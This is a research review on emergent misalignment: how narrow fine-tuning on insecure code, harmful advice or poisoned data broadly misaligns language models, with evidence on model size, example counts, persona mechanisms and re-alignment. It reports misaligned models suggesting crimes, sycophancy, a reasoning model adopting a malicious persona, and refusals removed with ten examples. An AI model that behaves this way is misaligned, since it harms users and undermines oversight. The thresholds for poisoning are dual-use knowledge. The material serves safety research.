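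Their medical result partly reflects overlap between the training data and the test, however. Many of the 240 sentences concern harm and human safety, as does reckless medical advice, so a model could score badly by directly applying what it had learned, without becoming misaligned on distant subjects. On a separate test of truthfulness, which is further from the training data, only 7 of the 12 models got worse. Size still predicted how much worse (r = 0.72, p = 0.009), which suggests that the overlap doesn't explain the whole trend.

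Domingues and colleagues saw a similar contrast between datasets. Their eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions after training on insecure code, and 0.18 after training on incorrect financial advice. All eight models have 70 billion parameters or fewer, so the result for insecure code agrees with what Schreiber and Goldstein found at those sizes. A researcher who tested small models only with insecure code could therefore wrongly conclude that narrow data doesn't misalign them.

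GPT-4o is also more susceptible to bad advice than to insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training it on eight datasets, each containing 6,000 examples of incorrect advice on one subject, such as health or car maintenance. All eight misaligned it more than insecure code did, and to a similar degree. The researchers attribute the difference to how they generated the advice rather than to anything special about code. Subtly wrong advice misaligned the model slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

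Chua and colleagues' results show how much the gap between two models can depend on the data. The figures come from the *Peer Review File*, except the Qwen3-32B figure for insecure code, which Schreiber and Goldstein cite.

| Narrow data | Qwen3-32B, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Legal advice | 5% | 40% |
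| Insecure code | 0% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 reached a similar misalignment rate on all four datasets, while Qwen3-32B's rate varied widely. GPT-4.1's rate was less than three times Qwen3-32B's on medical advice but eight times Qwen3-32B's on legal advice, and on insecure code only GPT-4.1 was misaligned. If GPT-4.1 is the larger model, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed, the apparent effect of size could be modest or very large depending on the dataset.

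### Which claim about size the evidence supports

There is little evidence that susceptibility rises smoothly with size across all models and datasets. Below 200 billion parameters, the correlation in Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiment is weak, Turner and colleagues found a weak trend with Gemma as an exception, Domingues and colleagues found no trend, and Dickson's results lean toward larger models being less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein's Qwen3 results suggest that size might still have a steady effect within some families, but this effect would be small compared with the differences between families.

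Training on insecure code clearly misaligns several of the largest and most capable models but has little effect on most small ones, while training on harmful advice misaligns models of almost every size. It is less certain whether harmful advice misaligns larger models more strongly. Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment provides strong evidence that it does, but nobody has repeated the experiment above 200 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 results below that size conflict.

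Capability doesn't explain the pattern much better than size does. Among OpenAI's models, the newest one tested was the most susceptible. But in the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, though presumably more capable than older models of similar size. Newer training methods may have made them harder to misalign, or LoRA may change them less. Until someone tests a single recent family at many sizes, including several above 200 billion parameters, a small model's resistance to one narrow dataset is poor evidence about how a larger model would respond to it.

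## How many narrow examples it takes before a broad shift appears

A developer worried about a little bad data in a fine-tuning set needs to know how many bad examples it takes for misalignment to appear. There is less evidence on this than on how strongly a fixed dataset misaligns a model. For insecure code, estimates for open models range from about 1,000 to 4,600 examples, and the lowest comes from one of the largest models. A few hundred examples of harmful medical advice can be enough for models of any size.

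### More examples and repeated examples

*Emergent Misalignment*, a conference talk by Betley, Tan and colleagues on the insecure-code experiment, reports that misalignment grew with dataset size but did not increase when the model was trained for several epochs. Extra epochs add gradient steps but no new examples, so the number of steps alone can't explain why larger datasets produced more misalignment. Perhaps a model can memorise a small set of insecure programs, while the programs in a large, varied set have little in common except ill intent. The first epoch may also have already brought the model close to its maximum misalignment.

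Repetition did seem to increase misalignment in a more resistant model. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Google's Gemma-3-12B needed three epochs to reach 10% misaligned answers on any of the harmful-advice datasets, whereas a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached up to 36% after one epoch. Both results come from training all the weights rather than a LoRA.

Some examples also contribute more to a shift than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much each training example influenced the model's misalignment, then removed a fifth of the bad examples and trained again. Depending on the examples removed, the misalignment rate fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10. Largely the same examples were harmful across models, but the most influential ones differed between model families and sizes. The same thousand examples can therefore shift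 one model more than another, even if both learn equally fast.

### Mixtures of correct and incorrect data

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* measured how much of a dataset can be wrong before a model trained on it becomes misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied how many were wrong. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 1,500 examples (25%) were wrong. With insecure code, it took 4,500 (75%), and the misalignment was mild.

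Because the total stayed at 6,000 examples, the number of wrong examples and their share rose together. The model trained on 1,500 examples of wrong advice also saw 4,500 of correct advice, which may have reduced the misalignment, so 1,500 wrong examples alone might cause more. Betley and colleagues compared datasets of different sizes that contained only insecure code, and their results show that the number matters when the share stays at 100%. Neither experiment held the number fixed and varied the share.

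The threshold also depends on how sensitive the test is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This "toxic persona" feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data (300 examples) was wrong, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 test prompts.

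General test questions can also miss misalignment that appears only when prompts resemble the training data, so a threshold measured only on such questions may be too high. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful and harmless conversations, then tested it under a system prompt about coding. Averaged over all questions, misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, but on some individual questions it appeared abruptly or peaked at an intermediate share.

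*Subliminal Corruption* (2025) also reports an abrupt onset, in this case of sycophancy. As student models were trained on more poisoned examples, sycophancy jumped at about 250 examples, then stayed roughly level. Betley and colleagues instead saw misalignment grow gradually during training.

### When misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models at checkpoints throughout training, which makes it possible to estimate the onset of misalignment for several model sizes. For each run that became misaligned, they found the last "safe" checkpoint, where the model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse than the one trained on secure code. Each training step used 128 examples, so the number of examples the model had seen is the step number times 128. Where two runs became misaligned, the table gives both numbers.

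| Model | Total parameters | Last safe step | Examples by then | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 8, 8 | 1,024, 1,024 | 93%, 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 24, 12 | 3,072, 1,536 | 97%, 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 28 | 3,584 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 32 | 4,096 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 36 | 4,608 | 99% |

The checkpoints were four or five steps apart, so misalignment could have set in up to about 640 examples later than the table suggests.

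The first four models are in order of size, largest first. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 22 times as many parameters as the smallest of them and passed its last safe checkpoint after a quarter as many examples. However, four models would line up this way by chance one time in 24, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3.1, comes last. The order also disappears if size is measured by active parameters, because the Llama model is then the largest of the five.

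Only 7 of the 23 runs appear in the table, because the other 16 never became significantly misaligned. Counting those 16 as needing more than 5,400 examples would strengthen the trend, since most of them involved smaller models. But misalignment in some of these models may level off before it becomes significant, however many examples they are trained on.

The calculation also gives earlier onsets for models with large effects, because a large effect becomes statistically significant sooner. Suppose misalignment grew in a straight line from the first step in every run, and the test could detect a difference of half a point. A run that ended 4.4 points worse, like one of DeepSeek-V3.1's, would reach that level at about step 5 of 40, while a run that ended 1 point worse, like Qwen3-30B-Base's, would reach it at step 20. The onsets would differ fourfold even though misalignment began at the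 same step. The trend in onset with model size therefore partly reflects the trend in severity, and isn't separate evidence. In DeepSeek-V3.1's first run, though, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply, so its onset isn't just an artefact of the test.

Noise in the test may explain why DeepSeek-V3.1-Base comes last. Its reported differences and p-values imply that, at the end of training, it had to score roughly 1.7 to 2.1 points worse to count as misaligned, while about half a point was enough for Qwen3-30B-Base. Its misalignment could therefore have begun much earlier and gone undetected. The learning rates also differed between models, which could change when misalignment appeared in any of them.

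Some "safe" checkpoints were also less safe than they looked. Schreiber and Goldstein gave these checkpoints system prompts that encouraged malicious behaviour or insecure code. Qwen3-235B's safe checkpoint then gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the version trained on secure code. The broad change in this model had apparently begun before the last safe step. Under a prompt to be evil, DeepSeek-V3.1's safe checkpoint gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, which was closer to its secure version (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). The two models may therefore differ less in when the change begins than they appear to in the table.

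The number of examples at which the shift begins in GPT-4o is unknown, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein tried training GPT-4o on successive portions of the data, such as 100 examples at a time, but small portions produced no measurable change and large ones skipped past the transition.

### Other data and other tests

The order by size doesn't appear when models are trained on reckless medical advice. Eleven of the 12 open models had their last safe checkpoint between steps 1 and 4, or between 128 and 512 examples if the batch size was the same. The twelfth, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, had no safe checkpoint. Among the other eleven, the last safe step averaged 3.0 for the six models with 30 billion parameters or fewer and 3.4 for the five larger ones. The test overlaps with the training data here, so these counts partly measure how fast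 the models learned to give reckless advice.

Seven models became less truthful after this training. The four with more than 100 billion parameters had their last truthful checkpoint at step 20 or earlier, or had none, while the other three had theirs at step 32 or later. This gap could reflect a strong effect of size, but it could equally reflect a difference between model families, because the four larger models are all mixtures of experts and the three smaller ones are all Llamas.

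When trained on insecure code, the DeepSeek models became less truthful after 3 to 20 steps. Among the other models, the larger ones did not shift sooner. Llama-3.1-8B became less truthful after 20 and 31 steps, before Qwen3-235B (36) and GPT-OSS-120B (40). The case that larger models shift earlier therefore depends heavily on DeepSeek-V3.1.

These counts also affect how to read null results from small models. Taylor and colleagues found weak or no misalignment in two Qwen3 models after training on about a thousand examples of reward hacking. Even DeepSeek-V3.1 would still have looked safe after a thousand examples of insecure code, so the Qwen3 models may have had too little data. To avoid this problem, Domingues and colleagues used only datasets with at least 4,000 examples. Even that may be too few for insecure code in smaller models, since Qwen3-30B-Base still looked safe after 4,096.

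### How the broad trait follows the narrow lesson

In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiment, models had learned an average of 93% of the narrow task by the last safe checkpoint. This could mean that misalignment comes from unnecessary extra training and that a developer can stop before it appears, but two other studies suggest that the broad trait is more closely tied to learning the narrow task.

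In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several narrow datasets. In most cases, each halving of the training loss added about the same amount of misalignment. They then trained one of the Qwen models on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned. Some runs seemed better aligned by as much as 17 points out of 100 when tested on only 24 questions, but the largest advantage shrank to about 4 points with 200 or more questions. These results suggest that the number of examples matters mainly because it determines how well the model learns the data.

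Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a formula for the link. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, and measured the rate of such answers on that subject and on others. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the in-domain rate, p_out the out-of-domain rate, and α and β are constants fitted to each pair of subjects. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularisation mostly moved a model along the same line.

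The conversion stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, and this could make misalignment seem to arrive late. With invented constants for two distant subjects (α = −3 and β = 0.8), the formula gives:

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 30% |

A developer who watched only the narrow task would think training was nearly finished at 90%, just before most of the broad change happened. The model's learning of the narrow task and the broad trait would still have grown together throughout.

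Mukherjee and colleagues found that roughly the same line fit models of different families and sizes. If this held at every size, a larger model would need fewer examples to become broadly misaligned only if it learned the narrow data from fewer examples. But four of the five models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and the fifth has 14 billion, which is a very small range. In a model left out of the fit, the line also predicted unsafe answers less well (a median R² of 0.67, where 1 is perfect) than sycophantic ones (0.94). The researchers didn't test insecure code, where small and large models seem to differ most. They varied the number of training examples only in the largest model, from 2,048 to 6,144.

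### Removing refusals takes far fewer examples

Discussions of how easily a model's good behaviour breaks down often cite a much smaller number, ten examples, from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Ten examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with many harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. For Llama-2, training on ten examples took only five gradient steps.

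Ten examples is about a hundredth of the smallest number of insecure-code examples that produced a broad shift, but the change is narrower. The models were trained and tested on different harmful requests, so they had only to learn to stop refusing. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training makes relatively superficial changes, which would explain why so little data undoes them. A model that has stopped refusing produces harmful content when a user asks for it, while an emergently misaligned model can suggest a crime to someone who says they are bored. Betley and colleagues' control model, trained to comply with harmful requests, didn't become misaligned in that way. Ten examples is therefore a poor estimate of how many it takes to change a model's broader character.

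### Varying size and number of examples together

No published experiment appears to vary both model size and the number of narrow examples while measuring broad misalignment. The closest equivalent, Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), studies correcting bad traits rather than creating them. Canale trained seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same method for each, and tested them every 32 examples until bad answers fell to a set rate.

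The number of examples needed to bring false answers down to 10% fell roughly as N^−1.05, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about 11 times fewer. The number needed to bring risky answers about matters such as power-seeking and survival down to 5% fell as N^−0.52, so a model ten times larger needed about 3.3 times fewer. The trend for sycophancy was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

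In the first result, larger models had an advantage partly because they started closer to the target. Before training, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest only 12%. When Canale instead measured how many examples it took to halve each model's starting rate, the advantage of a tenfold larger model shrank from 11-fold to about 2.7-fold, and the uncertainty range included no advantage. The result for risky answers is more reliable because the starting rates barely changed with size. Even there, most of the advantage of size appeared among the smaller models, and the estimated trend was almost flat by 72 billion parameters.

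Canale mostly measured how fast models learn a trait from examples of that same trait, which is closer to in-domain learning than to emergent misalignment. Training on truthfulness also lowered the rate of risky answers by 16 percentage points, but that figure is an average over all the model sizes, so it doesn't show whether this spillover began after fewer examples in the larger models.

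## Why larger models might generalize more from a few narrow examples

The same narrow data might misalign a larger model more broadly for at least three reasons. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, harmful or not. They may also have learned more in pretraining about the kind of character who would write the narrow examples. Or a broad malicious rule may fit the narrow data better than a narrow rule does, by a margin that grows with model size. All three could be true, but they lead to different predictions about harmless traits and about which data is most dangerous to the largest models.

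### Faster learning of everything

Larger models learn to predict text from less data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that larger ones reached any given loss in fewer steps and with fewer examples. They fitted the loss with

L = (N₀/N)^0.076 + (S₀/S)^0.76

where N is the number of parameters and S the number of gradient steps with very large batches. The constants N₀ and S₀ are about 8.8 × 10¹³ and 2,100. The first term is the error that remains however long the model trains, and the second shrinks as training continues.

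With these values, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 3,600 steps to reach a loss of 3.5, and a model with 1 billion needs about 1,800. To reach a loss of 3.0, they need about 22,000 and 3,900 steps, respectively. The larger model's advantage grows from twofold to more than fivefold because 3.0 is close to the lowest loss the smaller model can reach.

Those models started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much that head start is worth. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared each one with a model of the same size trained only on Python. Then they worked out how much more Python the second model would have needed to predict code equally well. Their transfer law gives this amount as

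D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_T is how much more Python, in characters, the model would have needed without pretraining. D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters, and N is the number of parameters. The exponents α and β set how fast D_T grows with fine-tuning data and with model size, respectively. For transfer from English text to Python, the constant k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

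Suppose a model trains on 300,000 characters of Python, which is a few thousand lines. If the model has 100 million parameters, the law gives a D_T of 19,000 × 9.7 × 1,096, or about 200 million characters. If it has 1 billion parameters, D_T is about 480 million, so a model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much out of pretraining when it trains on the same code. The law is approximate. For a 40-million-parameter model and this amount of code, it predicts that D_T is about 475 times D_F, while Hernandez and colleagues measured a ratio of roughly 1,000.

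The advantage looks much greater when we hold the benefit, D_T, fixed and compare how much fine-tuning data each model needs. A tenfold larger model needs about 130 times less Python (10 to the power 0.38/0.18), a ratio that Hernandez and colleagues round to 100. The ratio is this large because α is small, not because large models learn 100 times more from each example. Doubling the fine-tuning data raises D_T by only 13%, so it takes far more data to make up for a smaller model. When the researchers added other programming languages to the pretraining text, β stayed at 0.38 but α fell to 0.096, and the same calculation gives a ratio of about 9,000.

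Experiments on traits have found far smaller reductions in the number of examples needed. In Canale's study, a model ten times larger needed about 3.3 times fewer examples to stop giving risky answers. The transfer law may not apply to traits, since Hernandez and colleagues tested it only on predicting ordinary Python code. It also holds only for datasets at most a tenth the size needed to bring a model within 1% of its best possible loss. With much more data than that, pretraining made their smallest models worse than models trained on Python alone, perhaps because the pretrained weights were hard to change.

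The form of the law is uncertain too. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a different formula to a model with 2.8 billion parameters:

L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, E is the lowest possible loss, and A, α and β are fitted constants. The formula has no term for model size, but it shows that beyond some point more pretraining hardly reduces the need for fine-tuning examples, because the transfer gap G remains however long pretraining lasts.

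If faster learning is the whole explanation, larger models should also need fewer examples to pick up harmless traits, by about the same factor. Two findings fit this prediction. Canale's larger models needed fewer examples to become truthful, and in the 24-model study of poisoned data, larger models moved further on behaviours they were directly trained to show. The explanation would be weaker if model size gave a larger advantage for harmful traits than for harmless ones that are equally hard to learn, or if a large and a small model learned the narrow task equally well but differed in how far the trait spread.

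### A character the model already knows how to write

To predict text written by all sorts of people, a model has to learn how different people write, including cruel and dishonest ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice might then only strengthen a character the model has already learned, which should take far fewer examples than building a new one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, sets out this view and proposes that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. A programmer who slips security holes into someone's code unasked is probably malicious or careless and would behave badly elsewhere too, while one who writes insecure code because a teacher requested it is just being helpful. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on the same code did not cause broad misalignment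 when users had asked for insecure code.

Experiments on GPT-4o support the idea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a search through 2.1 million internal features for those that became more active after training on wrong answers. Adding one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several other features that controlled misalignment represented sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

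The same researchers used reinforcement learning to produce broad misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in text before answering. This kind of training gives the model only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example. The researchers take the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In its reasoning, the misaligned o3-mini sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

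Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's internal activity therefore came from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in largely the same few directions. The average overlap between subjects was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas random directions would overlap by 0.0008.

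Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout narrow fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that broad misalignment in this model depends on something already there. It doesn't show that the broad trait can be separated from the narrow one, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The evidence on intent is also weaker. Nadaf found that the first gradient step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. But a step on ordinary harmless conversations aligned even more closely with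 that direction. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

Nadaf examined a model that had already been through assistant training, so the directions might not come from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues, who studied how emergent misalignment develops during training, have some evidence that pretraining does matter. They recorded a pretrained model's internal activity on each test question before any fine-tuning, and used it to predict how misaligned the answers to that question would be after narrow training.

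*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor properties of the training data, including the length of the answers, and argues that evidence of stable internal signatures is limited. If so, some of the differences between models could come from how each one reacts to the length and style of the examples, and have little to do with characters.

How far a trait spreads also depends on the role the model plays during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the important factor is how close this role is to the model's default character. They fine-tuned 120 copies of two models under different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message, and tested whether each new behaviour appeared under other prompts. The further the role was from the default, the more the behaviour stayed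 confined to it, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, the harmless habit of mentioning goblins spread widely when it was trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

None of these studies compares model sizes, and Marks and colleagues leave open how their account depends on scale. Larger models might represent malicious characters more precisely, which would help narrow data strengthen the character that fits it. But they might also keep different roles further apart, so a trait learned in an unusual role would spread less. The explanation would be doubtful if Nadaf's directions were equally strong in small and large models of one family but the large models became far more misaligned.

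### How much evidence each example carries

Persona selection suggests a simple way to calculate how many examples are needed to shift a model's traits. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version in which fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. They consider this version somewhat too strong, but it shows what could make that number depend on model size.

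Suppose the answers in the training data come from either an ordinary assistant or a malicious character. After n examples, the odds on the malicious character are

ln(odds) = ln(prior odds) + n · e

where the prior odds are the odds before training and e is the average evidence per example. Evidence is measured in nats, the units of natural logarithms. An example carries 0.05 nats if the malicious character was 5% more likely to write it than the ordinary assistant, and 0.2 nats if it was 22% more likely.

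If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 (an invented figure), reaching even odds takes 6.9 nats of evidence. That is about 138 examples at 0.05 nats each, or about 35 at 0.2 nats each. The table lists the number of examples needed for other prior odds.

| Prior odds | Examples at 0.05 nats | Examples at 0.1 nats | Examples at 0.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 92 | 46 | 23 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 138 | 69 | 35 |
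| 1 to 1,000,000 | 276 | 138 | 69 |

The evidence per example matters much more than the prior odds. Suppose safety training has made the malicious character a thousand times less likely in a large model than in a small one, with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 in the large model and 1 to 1,000 in the small one. If the large model gets four times as much evidence from each example, it still needs half as many examples (69 compared with 138). Careful safety training would then offer little protection against narrow data, even though it improves the model's initial behavior.

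A larger model could get more evidence from each example because it is better at recognising what is wrong with the example. If a model can't distinguish insecure code from secure code, an insecure example is no more evidence of a malicious programmer than of an ordinary one, so e is close to zero. Harmful medical advice is easier to recognise, which would explain why training on it shifts the traits of most small models while training on insecure code has little effect.

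It also implies that the advantage of size should be greatest for subtly bad data and nearly disappear for blatantly bad data, but nobody seems to have tested this. Recognition can't be the only factor, though, because severity also rose steeply with size in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment.

Two findings about the data fit the Bayesian picture. Betley and colleagues found that misalignment grew with the number of different examples but not with extra passes through them, which fits because a repeated example adds no new evidence. Nadaf found that a fixed number of bad examples caused more misalignment when spread over four subjects, and the increase was larger than the extra variety alone could explain. This fits because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one subject, such as medicine, where the adviser might merely be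 ignorant. The Bayesian picture doesn't explain why Gemma-3-12B became noticeably misaligned only after three passes through the same data.

The numbers in the table are also much lower than the real ones. The most easily misaligned open model still looked safe after about 1,000 examples of insecure code. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, each example would provide at most 0.007 nats of evidence. Either the code is very weak evidence of malice, or gradient training uses the evidence far less efficiently than Bayes' rule would.

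Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested a similar formula. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. In their formula, the evidence per example is

e = K · ln(P⁺ / P⁻)

where P⁺ is the probability of the example under the correct task, P⁻ its probability under the other tasks, and K a measure of how efficiently the model uses examples. By fitting the formula to a model's answers, they could estimate its prior odds separately from the evidence it draws from each example.

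They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and found that safety training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour any harder to learn from examples. This supports the idea that safety training makes a malicious character less likely but does not remove it.

In experiments on toy models, however, Arora and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning data before their prior shifted. They trained small models on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. The prior swung abruptly towards that source once there was enough data. If this holds for real models, a larger model's default character should be harder to change.

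But the largest toy model had only 114 million parameters. It was also pretrained for only 5 epochs, while a model a fifth of its size was pretrained for 27, because the researchers gave every model the same amount of compute. Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining makes models easier to disturb, so the smaller models may have shifted sooner because they had trained for longer.

### When the broad rule is the easier one to learn

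A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) compares these two rules. To get a model to learn the narrow rule, the researchers had to penalize it for departing from the original model's predictions. The broad rule reached a lower loss and withstood random disturbance better. Different harmful datasets also led to the same internal direction for general misalignment. This direction affected predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow one did, which suggests that pretraining had already made the broad concept important.

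The broad rule fits better even though every training example is about medicine. This may be because the model has to identify the subject before applying a narrow rule, and it sometimes gets the subject wrong. For example, a question about jaw pain could be medical or dental. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a few confident mistakes increase the loss a lot.

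To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model with the broad rule gives the bad answer a probability of 90% on every question, for an average loss of 0.11. A model with the narrow rule does the same on 95% of the questions but misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical, and gives the bad answer a probability of only 1% on those. Its average loss is 0.33, three times as high, so training favours the broad rule.

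If this is the mechanism, larger models might generalize less. They should be better at telling medical questions from others, and if the failure rate fell from 5% to 1%, the loss of the narrow rule would drop to 0.15, removing most of the broad rule's advantage. Larger models could generalize the trait more only if the broad rule improved even faster, for instance because they have a more unified concept of malice.

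The paper's abstract reports no comparison between model sizes, so its result helps explain why emergent misalignment happens but isn't evidence that it gets worse with size. Getting that evidence would require measuring the gap in loss between the broad and narrow rules at several sizes within one model family. If the gap shrank as models grew, this explanation would imply narrower changes in frontier models.

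### More transfer or better learning of the narrow task

A larger model may give more misaligned answers on subjects far from its training examples for either of two reasons. It may have learned the narrow task more thoroughly, or it may carry more of what it learned over to other subjects. Only the second would mean that larger models generalize differently.

Kaplan and colleagues found that, in ordinary text prediction, larger models did better on unfamiliar text only because they did better on familiar text. They trained models on web pages and tested them on other text, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss on the other text was higher by a roughly constant amount, whatever the loss on web pages.

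Mukherjee and colleagues found something similar for unsafe and sycophantic answers. On the probit scale, the bell-curve scale used in their formula, in-domain and out-of-domain rates lay close to a single line for each pair of subjects. If the line had a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −0.5, a small model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of in-domain questions would do so on 31% of out-of-domain questions. A larger model that learned the narrow task better and reached 84% in-domain would reach 54% out-of-domain. Both models are on the same line, so the small one would also reach 54% if it learned the narrow task equally well. The gap between 31% and 54% therefore doesn't show that the larger model generalizes more. To show greater transfer, the larger model would have to be above the line, say at 70% out-of-domain.

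The lines fit well when the researchers pooled their five models, with an R² of about 0.9 or higher for all 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison. They don't seem to be a product of the grading, because the rates still followed a line under Betley and colleagues' stricter criteria, which lowered the share of answers counted as unsafe from 25.4% to 4.3%.

But some models depart from the shared line. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 when tested on medical questions, while the other four models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. With an intercept of −0.5, a slope of 0.16 would raise the out-of-domain rate only from 31% to 37% as the in-domain rate rose from 50% to 84%. Models of similar size can therefore differ a lot in how much of what they learn transfers to other domains.

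The line is also less reliable for a model left out of the fit. For unsafe answers, the typical error was about 10 percentage points, and in 7 of 50 tests the prediction was worse than using the left-out model's average. Errors this large could easily obscure a moderate effect of size. Only two of the models, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, allow a comparison within one family, and one is only twice the size of the other.

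The line may not stay the same at hundreds of billions of parameters, because other changes can move it. Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of runs that each trained only three of a model's layers and had nearly equal in-domain rates of at least 50%. Models trained only in their last three layers typically gave 28 percentage points fewer unsafe answers on other subjects than models trained only in their first three. The rank of the LoRA, however, hardly affected the slope. The researchers also cite earlier work on classifiers in which different pretraining changed the line, and larger models usually have different pretraining.

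For harmful advice, the simplest explanation of a size effect is that larger models learn the narrow task better, though the evidence comes from a narrow range of sizes. For insecure code, greater transfer to behavior outside the task seems a better explanation. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, Qwen3-30B-Base and DeepSeek-V3.1 both learned nearly all of the coding task, but DeepSeek-V3.1 became far more misaligned.

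Even this comparison is inconclusive, because both models scored close to 100% on the coding task. On the probit scale, 99% and 99.9% are as far apart as 50% and 78%, but the difference is barely detectable with a hundred prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 could have learned the coding task considerably better without a noticeably higher in-domain score. A fairer test would stop training each model at the same moderate in-domain rate, such as 80%, and compare how often the models misbehave on other subjects. If the larger model still misbehaved more, faster learning could not be the reason. Repeating the test with a harmless habit, such as mentioning goblins, would show whether the extra transfer is specific to malice.

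## How many examples it takes to re-align a misaligned model

Re-alignment is further training that brings a misaligned model back to acceptable behaviour. If larger models pick up bad traits from fewer examples, they may also need fewer to re-align. In some experiments, researchers reported success after only 40 to 200 good examples, but in another, traces of misalignment remained after 10,000. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers counted as recovery.

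### Three levels of recovery

At the first level, a recovered model gives good answers to the standard test questions for emergent misalignment. At the second, it also gives good answers when the prompt resembles the harmful training data, for example when someone asks a model once trained on insecure code to format its answer as a Python string. At the third, it resists being misaligned again. A reasonable standard is that misaligning it a second time takes at least as many harmful examples as the first.

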